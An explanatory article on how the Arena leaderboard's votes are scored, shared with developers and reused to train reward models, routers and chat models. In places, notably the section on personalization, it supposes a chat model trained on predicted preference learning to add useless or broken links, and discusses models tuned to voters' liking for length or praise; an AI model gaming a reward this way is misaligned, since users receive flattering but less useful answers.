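# Arena votes as training data: how preference leaderboards feed back into the models they rank

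## How arena votes are cast, scored and reused in training

The Arena is a public website that ranks AI language models by the votes of its visitors. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the answer they prefer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By June 2026 it had collected more than 82 million votes.

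*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that consumers, investors and technology companies treat such rankings as a credible sign of quality. Developers therefore want their models to rank well. They also train chat models on the same kind of judgment that Arena voters make, and the Arena shares some of its prompts and votes with them, so a company can tune a model to please the public that will rank it.

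People disagree about whether training on Arena data is a problem. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that it rewards models for fitting the Arena rather than for general quality. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The company that runs the Arena, then called LMArena, wrote in June 2025 that helping models adapt to the preferences of millions of people is a good thing.

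### One battle

Suppose someone wants a deposit back from a landlord and asks for a polite but firm letter. The Arena picks two models and sends the request to both. The two letters appear side by side without the models' names. The user can vote for either letter, choose "tie" or "both are bad", or send a follow-up message and vote later. After the vote, the site reveals the names and picks new models for the next prompt, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes. Each comparison is called a battle. Only votes cast before the reveal count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

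Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site's founders asked for comparisons rather than scores because a large crowd has no common grading standard, and choosing the better of two answers doesn't require one. The only guidance in Arena's *How It Works* is to decide which answer best fits one's needs. Nobody pays the voters or asks them to check facts. A vote for one letter over another may mean that it got the law right, was shorter or sounded kinder, and the record does not show which.

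Most early battles were brief. The 243,329 conversations that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024 averaged 1.3 turns, and the answers averaged 269 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 200 English words.

The Arena filters votes before counting them. It drops conversations in which a model reveals its identity, and since September 2025 it has also dropped voters whose choices look statistically arbitrary. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the site began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles in March 2026, and began counting those votes in May. In these battles, users favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its maker had also supplied the earlier part of the conversation. The Arena now corrects for both biases, which are unrelated to the quality of an answer.

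### From votes to a score

A simple win rate would be misleading, because a model that meets weak opponents wins more often. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor one number for its strength. If model A has the rating a and model B the rating b, then on the scale that the Arena displays

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

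The predicted chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two ratings. If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −1/4 and 10 to that power is about 0.56, so A's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%. A 200-point lead raises it to 76%. Chiang and colleagues write the same formula with the constant e in place of 10 and without the 400, which changes only the units.

A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The method can therefore compare two models that have never been matched against each other, provided they have opponents in common. Chiang and colleagues let the outcome of a battle take any value between 0 and 1, which allows for ties.

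Zheng, Sheng and colleagues launched the site with Elo ratings (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023), the chess system that adjusts both players' ratings after every game. Elo suits chess players, whose skill changes, better than models that stay the same. In December 2023 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, switched to calculating ratings from all the votes together. It reported in a *Chatbot Arena* update (2023) that the ratings had become much more stable.

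Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. New and leading models appear in battles more often than others, so the score calculation reweights the votes to correct for this. Arena can also apply what it calls style control, which adds features of the answers, such as length and formatting, to the calculation so that models are compared with those features held equal.

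Gaps at the top of the table are small. On 22 November 2026 the Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than the runner-up, and by the formula a 7-point lead means winning 51% of battles. The model in fifteenth place was 34 points behind the leader and should still win 45% of battles against it. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, should beat the leader more than one time in five. A developer that raises its model's win rate against close rivals from 50% to 55% may therefore climb a dozen places, whatever caused the improvement.

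Random error also matters more when the models' scores are this close. Since November 2025 the Arena has shown a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, which gives the best and worst ranks consistent with the margins of error.

Giving each model a single number is also a strong simplification, because it averages over whatever users happened to ask and whoever happened to vote. A model that is excellent at tax law but dull in conversation gets little credit for its tax knowledge if few voters ask about tax.

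### How developers train on comparisons

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing, until it can continue almost any passage. But a good continuation of a question is sometimes another question rather than an answer. The later stages of training, called post-training, turn this predictor into an assistant.

Turning a language model into an assistant usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to reproduce the answers, which teaches it to respond like an assistant. Good examples are expensive to write, and most people can judge an answer, such as a poem, more easily than they can write one. An example on its own also does not show why one acceptable answer is better than another.

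Developers also collect comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. With enough comparisons, developers can train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Training adjusts the network until the answers people preferred tend to receive higher scores, normally using the Bradley–Terry formula with two answers in place of two competitors. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no person has read.

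Developers use those scores to train the chat model through reinforcement learning. The chat model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This cycle then repeats. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model, because the reward model only estimates human judgment and can give high scores to strange text. The full procedure, from human comparisons through the reward model to the adjusted chat model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

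Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does a similar job without a separate reward model. It works on the chat model's own probabilities. For each answer in a comparison, one calculates how much more likely the model is to write it now than when this stage of training began, as a difference of logarithms. Call this number g for the preferred answer and h for the rejected one. DPO then treats the two numbers like Bradley–Terry strengths:

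P(preferred answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(g − h)))

The developer sets the constant β, and a larger value keeps the model closer to its starting point. Training raises this probability across all the comparisons, so the model shifts toward the preferred answers and away from the rejected ones. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference tuning.

Both need records that consist of a prompt, two answers and a verdict, which is what an arena vote provides. Votes for a tie or "both are bad" have no winner, but a developer can leave those out. Chiang and colleagues list the arena data beside two collections made for training assistants. One of these, from the AI company Anthropic, holds 338,704 conversations judged by 143 people in one language. The Arena at that time had fewer conversations but 90,051 users and 149 languages.

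Hays and colleagues point out that RLHF compares answers to a given prompt, while a leaderboard compares models. When a voter prefers the second letter to the landlord, the leaderboard counts a win for the model that wrote it. A reward model trained on the same vote learns something about what people prefer in a letter.

### The loop

Put together, the ranking and the training form a cycle:

1. Users vote, and the Arena turns their votes into a public ranking.
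2. Prompts and votes reach developers. The Arena's policy is to share conversation data with the makers of unreleased models that it tests, and developers can draw on public datasets and on the traffic to their own models as well. Since September 2025 they have also been able to buy detailed analyses of how users respond to their models, a business that had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, as Constantin reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).
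3. Developers use this material to train or select their next models.
4. The new models enter the Arena, often before release and under a code name, and users vote on them.

The Arena's own pages document most of how votes are cast, scored and reused. Training is the hardest part to see from outside because developers seldom publish what goes into post-training. Singh and colleagues think it likely that developers make active use of arena data, but they infer this from the incentives. LMArena made a stronger claim in 2025, telling its users that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained". At least one model is also publicly known to have been made to appeal to voters. In April 2025 the Arena said that a version of Meta's Llama 4 on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced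 in Willison, 2025).

### Three ways to gain

A developer can benefit from the Arena by choosing among model variants, by training on the prompts or by training on the votes. People who argue about the leaderboard often conflate the three.

A developer can use arena scores to choose among variants of a model without training on arena data. It enters several versions under anonymous labels and releases the one that scores best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Part of the benefit is luck, since every score contains random error and the highest of several scores is, on average, too high. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between.

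The Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error of the two scores overlap. It also calculated that this sort of luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the effect fades as new votes come in. This answers the complaint about luck, but a variant that voters really do prefer, perhaps because it is warmer or more talkative, will keep its lead however many new votes come in. The Arena considers finding such a variant a service to developers because it helps them identify their best model, but that depends on how well popularity with voters matches quality.

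A developer can train a model on arena prompts without using any votes. It collects the questions users ask, finds good answers from any source and fine-tunes the model on them. The model then improves at the tasks that are common on the site, and if those differ from what people need elsewhere, the ranking will overstate the improvement. LMArena has argued that models cannot prepare in this way because about 70% of each month's prompts are new.

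Fresh prompts offer much less protection against training on the votes. The developer feeds the votes into a reward model or into DPO, and the chat model learns which features of an answer win. Some of these features are real merits, such as correct code. Others may reflect voters' habits, such as a liking for long answers or praise. Together they make up what could be called arena taste, which the model can apply to questions nobody has asked before.

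Evidence about one of these routes therefore does not settle the others. In the best-known experiment in the dispute, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on different mixtures of data. As the share of arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a fixed rival rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They measured this on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts, with another language model judging the answers. The Arena objected that no human had voted on any of the answers. The result is good evidence that training on arena data helps with arena questions, but it does not measure how much a model would gain with real voters.

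## Which arena data developers and the public can get

Some developers can get far more arena data than others. Anyone can download several hundred thousand battles. Companies with models on the Arena also receive prompts that the public never sees, and they can buy evaluations that come with samples of user feedback.

### The public releases

The people who built the Arena expected developers to train on its votes. In July 2023, three months after launch, they published 33,000 conversations with votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) listed "Train better models with RLHF" among the possible uses. LMSYS stressed how expensive such data is, citing an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on human preference data for Llama 2, none of which was available to outsiders.

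More releases followed:

| Released | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 33,000 battles from April to June 2023 | Prompts, both answers, model names, votes |
| September 2023 | 1 million conversations with 25 models (LMSYS-Chat-1M) | Prompts and answers, but no votes |
| 2024 | 55,000 battles | Prompts, both answers, model names, votes |
| 2025 | 106,000 battles from June to August 2024 | Prompts, both answers, model names, votes |
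| 2025 | 140,000 battles from 17 April to 25 July 2025 | Prompts, both answers, model names, votes, counts of length and formatting |
| April 2026 | The full history of published leaderboards | Scores, but no conversations or votes |

Before releasing the 2023 battles, LMSYS tried to remove conversations containing personal information, but it kept many offensive ones so that researchers could study them. It warned developers to filter the data before training a chatbot on it. Users also had to follow the terms of the company whose model wrote each answer. Those terms can rule out some training, because AI companies commonly forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing ones.

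The 140,000 battles from 2025 carry a CC-BY-4.0 licence, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, so anyone may copy, adapt and sell the data if they credit the source. This dataset is the most convenient of the releases for training a reward model. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (2025), it includes full conversations in more than 100 languages, labels for subjects such as mathematics and creative writing, and the length and formatting counts that the Arena uses for style control.

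*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng et al., 2023) describes a million conversations released in September 2023. Zheng and colleagues collected them from 210,000 IP addresses, partly on the Arena and partly on a demonstration page for their own chatbot, Vicuna. The conversations cannot train a reward model because they don't include votes, but they can train a chat model. Zheng and colleagues report that models they trained on some of the conversations performed about as well as Vicuna.

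Some smaller sets cover particular uses or disputes. *Search Arena* (Miroyan et al., 2026) provides 24,000 paired conversations with models that search the web and about 12,000 votes. In April 2025, after questions about Llama 4's ranking, the Arena released more than 2,000 of that model's battles for public review, according to a statement that Willison reproduced.

Singh and colleagues gathered about 2 million battles from April 2023 to August 2024 that the Arena had made public, and 90% of them had no prompts or answers. The records without text give the names of the two models, the winner, and labels for language and subject. That is enough to calculate a ranking but not to train a reward model, which also requires the answers.

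The Arena also removes repeated prompts from the public sets before release. Singh and colleagues found that battles with private variants appear to be missing too, so outsiders cannot study the tests that helped a company choose which model to launch.

The four main releases that include both text and votes contain at most about 334,000 battles, since some may overlap. That is about 0.4% of the 82 million votes Arena had collected by June 2026 across all formats, from text to video. Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months* (2026), put the number of conversations at over 700 million. Arena itself can use far more of this data than it has released, and in October 2026 it reported training image generators on 5 million of its votes.

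### Prompts that reach developers directly

Many of the models in battles run on their developers' servers, and the Arena sends them prompts through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. These developers can therefore record every prompt sent to their models without asking the Arena for the data, but the requests do not include users' votes.

A developer whose model runs on another company's servers can't record the Arena's requests on its own API. Singh and colleagues note that it often has to rely on the public releases or ask the Arena for a share of the battles involving its models. Cohere recorded 567,319 requests from the Arena on its own API. When Cohere asked, the Arena also gave it 43,729 battles, covering March 2024 to March 2025. These include the votes, which the API records lack.

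The direct route can also reveal something about what voters like. In the version of the site that launched in May 2025, users could continue a conversation with two new models after voting. LMArena explained that both new models received the winning answer in the conversation history. After a tie, each received one of the two earlier answers. A developer whose model joined at this point could therefore see a rival's winning answer, but not the answer it beat, and could not be certain that it had won rather than tied. About 30% of the votes in the 140,000-battle release came from these later rounds.

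A developer that enters more models in the arena collects more prompts. When Singh and colleagues increased their variants from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A company that tests many private variants to find the best-scoring one therefore also collects training material.

### How the sharing policy changed

The Arena published a data-sharing policy in March 2024. In the May 2024 version, LMSYS promised to periodically release 20% of the votes, along with the prompts, answers and model names. Developers could ask for early access to battles involving their own models, but LMSYS would give them only data that it also planned to publish. A company testing an unreleased model would receive the model's score and up to 20% of the votes.

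LMSYS said it held back the other 80% to reduce the risk of overfitting and test leakage. Less than a year earlier, it had suggested training on its data. It evidently saw that such training could help developers improve their models but also make the ranking less reliable.

In the next version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* (2025), the company promised that from 1 July 2025 it would publish every vote behind the public leaderboard, with the model names, so that outsiders could reproduce the ranking. It no longer promised to release a particular share of the prompts and answers, and said only that it might release some from users who had agreed. The change helped people check the leaderboard but did little for outsiders who wanted to train a reward model.

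LMArena also dropped the rule that developers would receive only data that the public would get later. Developers could still ask for battles involving their own models, but the public might now never get those battles. Previously, developers only got them earlier than everyone else.

Arena removed both percentages from the April 2026 version. It now promises to release "a fraction" of its data and sets no upper limit on what it shares with developers from tests of their unreleased models. At least 20% of battles must be between publicly available models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased model. Arena still says that anyone can audit the leaderboard with public data. Outsiders can test the method with a sample of votes, but they would need all the votes to recalculate the current scores.

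The French government runs a more open arena for a mainly French-speaking audience. By February 2026, it had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. The government publishes the data continuously under an open licence after filtering it for privacy (*compar:IA*, 2026). This gives large and small developers the same access, but it also lets all of them train on the votes, the risk LMSYS gave as its reason for holding data back.

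### Paying for feedback

Customers of the evaluation service that LMArena launched in September 2025 get an analysis, a guaranteed delivery date and "representative samples of feedback data", according to the company's *AI Evaluations* (2025). The samples let customers check the results, as SiliconANGLE (2026) also reported. LMArena did not give the samples' size in the announcement or state whether customers could train on them.

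LMArena's own account of its business suggests that customers want more than a score. When it was still deciding what to sell, the company expected AI companies to want evaluations "to speed up model development". Constantin reports that its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, later said it competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which sell human judgments that developers use in post-training. Arena's customers probably pay it from the same budgets they use for those firms, but this does not prove that they train on the samples they buy.

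Arena's agreements with users would allow much wider sharing. Its *Privacy Policy* permits it to give prompts and votes to AI developers for "evaluating, improving, and developing their products and services". It may also share whether a user highlighted or copied an answer, which could help a developer infer preferences even when nobody votes. Under the *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), users also grant Arena a permanent licence to earn money from what they write and the answers they receive. The terms forbid outsiders to collect data from the site automatically, so a researcher without a partnership has to work with what Arena publishes.

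### Who received the most

Singh and colleagues estimated how the Arena's data had been divided among developers by April 2025:

| Recipient | Estimated share of the data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models together | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models together | 8.9% |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. In this count, a "fully open-source" model also has a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8% of the arena data, 68 times as much as a group of leading academic and nonprofit labs that included Stanford, Princeton and the Allen Institute for AI.

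Singh and colleagues could not see what each company had received, so they estimated it from the number of battles the public leaderboard listed for each model. They counted each appearance in a battle as one prompt delivered to the model's developer. The Arena had about 3 million votes at the time, and each battle involves two models, so the percentages are shares of about 6 million deliveries.

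The developers' data overlap because both models in a battle receive the same prompt. When a Google model meets an OpenAI model, the prompt counts once for each company. If OpenAI's models never met each other, their 20.4% of the 6 million deliveries would come from about 1.2 million different battles, or 41% of all battles. A large developer may therefore have seen a much larger share of users' prompts than the table suggests.

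The estimates could be wrong in either direction. They leave out prompts sent to private variants that never reached the leaderboard and prompts from conversations in which nobody voted, although developers receive both through their APIs. The estimates for open-weight models are probably too high, because other companies host many of these models and the developers never see the prompts. The estimates also don't show how much of the data anyone used for training.

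In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (2025), LMArena disputed the figure of roughly 9% for open-source models. It put open models at 40.9% and said its critics had left out open-weight families such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as "open". The two open categories in the table add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number, although LMArena did not say whether it was counting models or battles.

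The other dispute is about why some models appear so often. Singh and colleagues found that a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of the battles they sampled on a given day, while Reka, a small startup, peaked at 3.3%. These peaks come from small samples, and OpenAI's was 34 battles out of 100 on the day after it released GPT-4.5. Retirement also affects who gets data, because a retired model brings in no new prompts. Singh and colleagues counted 80% of proprietary models and 88% of open-weight ones as retired from the Arena.

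LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience, and that the biggest labs often have several of the best models. In June 2025 it added that it also favours new models so that it can score them sooner. These reasons are sensible and don't require favouritism toward large companies. But under this policy a developer near the top of the leaderboard receives more prompts than its rivals, and it can use them to train its next model. Reweighting the votes corrects the scores but doesn't fix this imbalance in data.

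## Predicting which answer a voter will prefer

Developers can use the Arena's votes to train a model that predicts other votes. Given a prompt and two answers, the model estimates the chances that a voter will pick the left answer, pick the right answer or call a tie. It closely resembles the reward models that developers use in training. How well anyone can predict votes therefore affects how much developers can learn from them about pleasing voters.

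### Scoring a prediction

Counting correct guesses treats a 51% guess and a 99% guess alike. Log loss takes confidence into account. For each battle, the penalty depends on the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome:

penalty = −ln(probability given to the voter's choice)

The log loss is the average penalty, and lower is better. The penalty is 0.22 if the predictor gave the actual outcome an 80% chance, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 4.61 if it gave 1%. Giving each of the three outcomes a one-third chance always scores ln 3, about 1.10, so a useful predictor has to score lower.

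In *Kaggle August 2024* (2024), a blogger describes submitting random guesses to a vote-prediction contest that heavily penalized overconfidence. Putting all the probability on one random outcome per battle scored 23.8, where lower is better. Splitting it randomly across the three outcomes scored 1.35, still worse than giving each outcome a probability of one third.

Even the best possible predictor would have a high log loss if voters were hard to predict. Suppose that in every battle the voter had a 55% chance of choosing one answer, a 25% chance of choosing the other and a 20% chance of calling a tie. Someone who knew those chances exactly would still have a log loss of 1.00.

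### The Kaggle competitions

LMSYS (2024) launched a vote-prediction contest in May 2024 on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. Entrants trained predictors on the 55,000 battles LMSYS released that year, involving more than 70 models, and predicted the votes in 25,000 hidden battles. Prizes totaled $100,000. LMSYS wanted to find out what people like in an answer besides correctness, and suggested entrants could also use the contest to test reward models.

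The winner combined several large models into one small one. Golubev, in *Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions*, who finished 33rd, described the method:

1. The winner started with large open-weight models, such as Llama 3 70B or Qwen2 72B, and trained them to predict votes.
2. The winner divided the data into five parts and trained in five rounds, leaving out a different part each time. This makes it possible to test each version on battles it has not seen.
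3. The winner then trained a much smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, to reproduce the large model's probabilities in each round. This is called distillation. The probabilities contain more information than the votes, because a vote shows only who won and a probability also shows how close the battle was.
4. This produced five small models. The winner averaged the weights that training had added to them and so obtained a single model.

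Zhou published the resulting predictor, a language model whose final layer has three outputs, one for each possible result of a battle. This layer replaces the usual one, which scores every possible next word.

The team that came fourth out of 1,849 used Gemma 2 9B from the start. Li explains in *Kaggle 4th Place Solution LMSYS Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions* that they added 33,000 examples to the official data and trained a first model. They then used that model to label 30,000 comparisons from another public dataset, and trained a new model on all the data. To make a prediction, they ran the model with the answers in each order and averaged the results, which cancels out any tendency to favour the left or right answer. The third-placed team also fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models, according to the code rbiswasfc published in *lmsys-arena*.

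These efforts did modestly better than guessing. CLIST, a site that tracks contest results, lists a log loss of 1.00 for 119th place, ahead of more than nine-tenths of the field. A predictor would score 1.00 if it gave the actual outcome a 37% chance every time, compared with 33% for a blind guess. CLIST lists 1.09 for 1,231st place, almost no better than guessing.

A second contest, the WSDM Cup, ran from November 2024 to February 2025 and offered $50,000 for predicting votes in many languages. The organisers of WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, wanted models that could stand in for human judges. They warned that existing language models, when asked to pick the better answer, can favour the answer they see first, longer answers and their own answers. The last bias was still large in September 2026, when Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often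 than humans do.

### Predicting from the prompt alone

The leaderboard is a simple vote predictor, though its predictions don't depend on what the user asked. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) treats rankings as vote predictors and fits separate rankings for different languages and kinds of task.

Splitting the votes into ever smaller groups soon leaves too few to work with. Only 0.6% of Arena prompts are about SQL, the database language. A stable SQL ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, so the Arena would have to collect about a million votes overall. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, got around this by training a language model to read a prompt and produce a full set of ratings for it. For a prompt z,

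P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b(z) − a(z))))

where a(z) and b(z) are the two models' predicted ratings on that prompt. If the ratings were the same for every prompt, this would be the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

To build the predictor, Frick and colleagues took an existing chat model and replaced its word-scoring layer with one that outputs 130 ratings, one for each model in their data. They then trained it on up to 1.5 million votes. The predictor isn't given the two answers, so it has to learn from past votes that one model tends to win on arithmetic and another on horror stories.

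Frick and colleagues also found a use for "both are bad" votes, which the ordinary Bradley–Terry model has no place for. They imagined an extra, bad model with a rating of zero and set

P(both are bad) = 1 / (1 + e^a + e^b)

If both real models are rated 0, the chance that the voter rejects both answers is one in three. If both are rated 2, it falls to about 6%. A high rating in this version therefore means voters seldom find the model's answers unacceptable, whereas an ordinary rating shows only how a model compares with its rivals.

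Frick and colleagues predicted votes much more accurately when they took the prompt into account. On 41,507 battles kept out of training, the ordinary leaderboard predicted votes somewhat better than guessing. The best prompt-based predictor's gain over the leaderboard was several times the leaderboard's gain over guessing. Predictions also improved with more votes and larger models.

The same predictor can run a router, a program that passes each prompt to the model most likely to win. Frick and colleagues entered four routers in the Arena in January 2025, each choosing among 34 models. All four beat the strongest single model available to them, Gemini-exp-1206. The best router scored 1,389 to Gemini's 1,364, a lead that corresponds to winning about 54% of battles between the two. The true lead may be smaller, because this router also outscored two larger ones, and the researchers attributed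 its unexpectedly high score to random variation.

A router could in principle win votes by sending prompts to whichever model has the most popular style. To check for real ability, Frick and colleagues tested theirs on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with verifiable answers. Their largest router scored higher than any single model in its pool. It had evidently learned something from the votes about which models answer correctly, although it had never trained on LiveBench.

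Arena released its own router, Max, in February 2026 and says the router draws on more than 5 million votes. *Introducing Max* reports that one version took first place on the overall leaderboard with a score of 1,500. A version designed for speed scored 1,495 and started answering more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. Arena made that version the default for chats with a single model. *Multimodal Max* reports that a later version, which also handles images, outranked every model it could choose from in all supported arenas except two for image editing.

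Max reached first place by choosing well among other companies' models, since it doesn't write answers itself. Vote data alone can therefore lift an entry to the top of the leaderboard. Users also benefit if the router sends their tax question to a model that is good at tax, but a higher score doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from matching questions to models with the right expertise.

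### What the answers add

A predictor has more information when it can use the text of the answers. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) fitted a statistical model to 115,396 English battles and tested it on another 12,921. The battles came from the two large public releases that cover the summers of 2024 and 2025. The model uses thirteen features of each answer, including its length, tables, emoji and hedging, along with a factual accuracy score from 0 to 10 that a language model assigned.

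Their results allow a comparison of what different kinds of information are worth:

| Information used | Average loss per battle |
|---|---|
| None (a third for each outcome) | 1.10 |
| How common each outcome is | about 1.01 |
| Which models wrote the answers | 0.98 |
| Also style and judged accuracy | 0.93 |
| Also how tastes vary between prompts and users | 0.92 |

These figures are not comparable with the Kaggle scores, because Fradkin and colleagues used "both are bad" as the third outcome and counted a tie as half a win for each side. Those choices make the overall frequencies more informative. Measured from 1.01, the models' names account for roughly a third of the improvement, and most of the rest comes from the answers. The split depends partly on which information is added first, because good models also tend to write more accurate answers.

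Accuracy had the largest effect of anything Fradkin and colleagues measured, but mainly when an answer was badly wrong. All else equal, a typical user would choose an answer scored 7 over one scored 3 in 73% of cases, but a perfect answer over one scored 7 in only 57%. Voters may not notice or mind small errors. The AI grader that scored the answers also makes mistakes, which could hide part of the effect. When a second AI grader checked a sample, the two put answers in the same broad band (low, middle or high) 81% of the time.

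People's tastes in style differ widely. The average user slightly prefers an answer with a table, yet an estimated 42% would rather have the same answer without one. About 46% dislike emoji. Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16% of users give no weight to accuracy. The data fit equally well if 10% mildly prefer less accurate answers, so neither figure is a reliable count of people who don't care about the truth.

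Knowing a user's tastes should therefore make that user's votes easier to predict. Fradkin and colleagues simulated users and used a router to choose among ten models' answers to each prompt. When the router used only the average user's tastes, its choice beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model, 54% of the time. When it also used the individual's tastes, its choice won 65% of the time, even though it picked models with lower benchmark scores on average. With data on 40 of a user's choices, it closed 58% of the gap between the two approaches.

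Real gains could be smaller, because no human voted on the router's choices. The statistical model that guided those choices also scored them. The simulation also assumes that a user who likes tables will keep liking them, but the public data link few votes to the same person over time. Some preferences that look lasting may reflect a passing mood or the needs of one question.

The simulation also shows how hard it is to choose a model before seeing its answers. A router that knew only the prompt did no better than always using Gemini. One reason is that the appeal of a model's answers to the same prompt varied from one attempt to the next, by about as much as one model's advantage over another on a given prompt. The routers that Frick and colleagues built did better with real voters, but they learned from many more votes and had more models to choose from.

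A developer can also tell one model what the user likes instead of switching models. Fradkin and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro instructions such as to be concise or to use tables, and their statistical model predicted that users would prefer the result to its usual answer 68% of the time. Links accounted for 42% of the gain over a new answer generated without those instructions. But a link raises the predicted preference whether or not it works, and some of the added links may be broken. A chat model trained to maximize this prediction could learn to add useless links.

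### How much is noise

Two voters can read the same letters to a landlord and prefer different ones. One may want to stay on good terms with the landlord, while the other has already decided to move out and sue. The predictor has this information only if the voters include it in the prompt.

If 70% of voters would choose answer A over answer B, the best possible predictor picks A and is right 70% of the time. Two randomly chosen voters would agree with each other 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The rate of agreement between voters is therefore not an upper limit on a predictor's accuracy.

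Arena data make it hard to measure even that rate, because each prompt normally gets just one vote. Almost no prompt appears with more than one pair of models in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a catalogue entry for 128,287 battles. LMSYS reported in 2024 that its users' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. This suggests that the votes are good on average, but experts could agree with the majority on easy battles and still often disagree on close ones.

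Some votes are hard to explain as taste. Li's team looked at training battles in which one model had returned an empty answer, and used them to estimate that the other answer had only an 88% chance of winning, with an 8% chance of a tie and a 4% chance of the empty answer winning. A few voters presumably clicked the wrong button or didn't read the answers.

Other disagreements are more systematic. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports substantial differences between groups of Arena voters, measured by how often two groups favour opposite models in the same pairing. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active users. These personal rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking under the Bradley–Terry model, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

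That figure probably exaggerates how much people differ. The users averaged 59 distinct prompts each, spread over 20 models with two models per battle, so a typical model appeared about six times in a user's record. A ranking based on so few battles would depend mostly on luck even if everyone had the same tastes. Gârbacea and colleagues got an average correlation of 0.43 from the same votes when they used Elo ratings, which move only a little after each battle.

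Ties and close matches make votes harder to predict. In the data that Fradkin and colleagues used, 17% of battles ended in a tie and another 15% in "both are bad". Whether someone calls a tie or picks the slightly better answer may depend on little more than habit. When two leading models are only a few points apart, knowing which models they are barely helps to predict the winner.

Prediction looks much better on battles with a clear winner. *DualEval* (2026) compares how often two reward models picked the answer that the voter had chosen, leaving out ties:

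| Type of prompt | Battles | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

Across all 891 battles, the proprietary model predicted the vote correctly about 75% of the time and the public one 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), an ordinary Llama 3 8B chat model used as a judge agreed with Arena voters 62.9% of the time. The samples behind the table are small, and the mathematics figure could easily be off by six points. Still, it is plausible that votes are easiest to predict in mathematics, where one answer is often right and the other wrong.

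A strong predictor can thus identify the winner in about three out of four battles that have one. Some of the remaining quarter may also be predictable, since the predictors that Frick and colleagues built were still improving as they added votes. To find the limit on accuracy, the Arena would have to show the same two answers to many people and count how often they disagree.

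## Training reward models on arena votes

The winner of the Kaggle contest built a predictor that takes both answers in a battle as input. A reward model scores one answer at a time, so developers train it by fitting the scores of the two answers in each battle to the vote between them.

### The loss for one vote

Write r(x, y) for the score, or reward, that the network gives to answer y when the prompt is x. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

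P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

This function of the gap between the two rewards is called the sigmoid. The penalty for a vote, called the loss, is the log loss that Kaggle used, with two outcomes instead of three:

loss = −ln P(winner beats loser)

Training adjusts the network to make the average loss over all the votes as small as possible.

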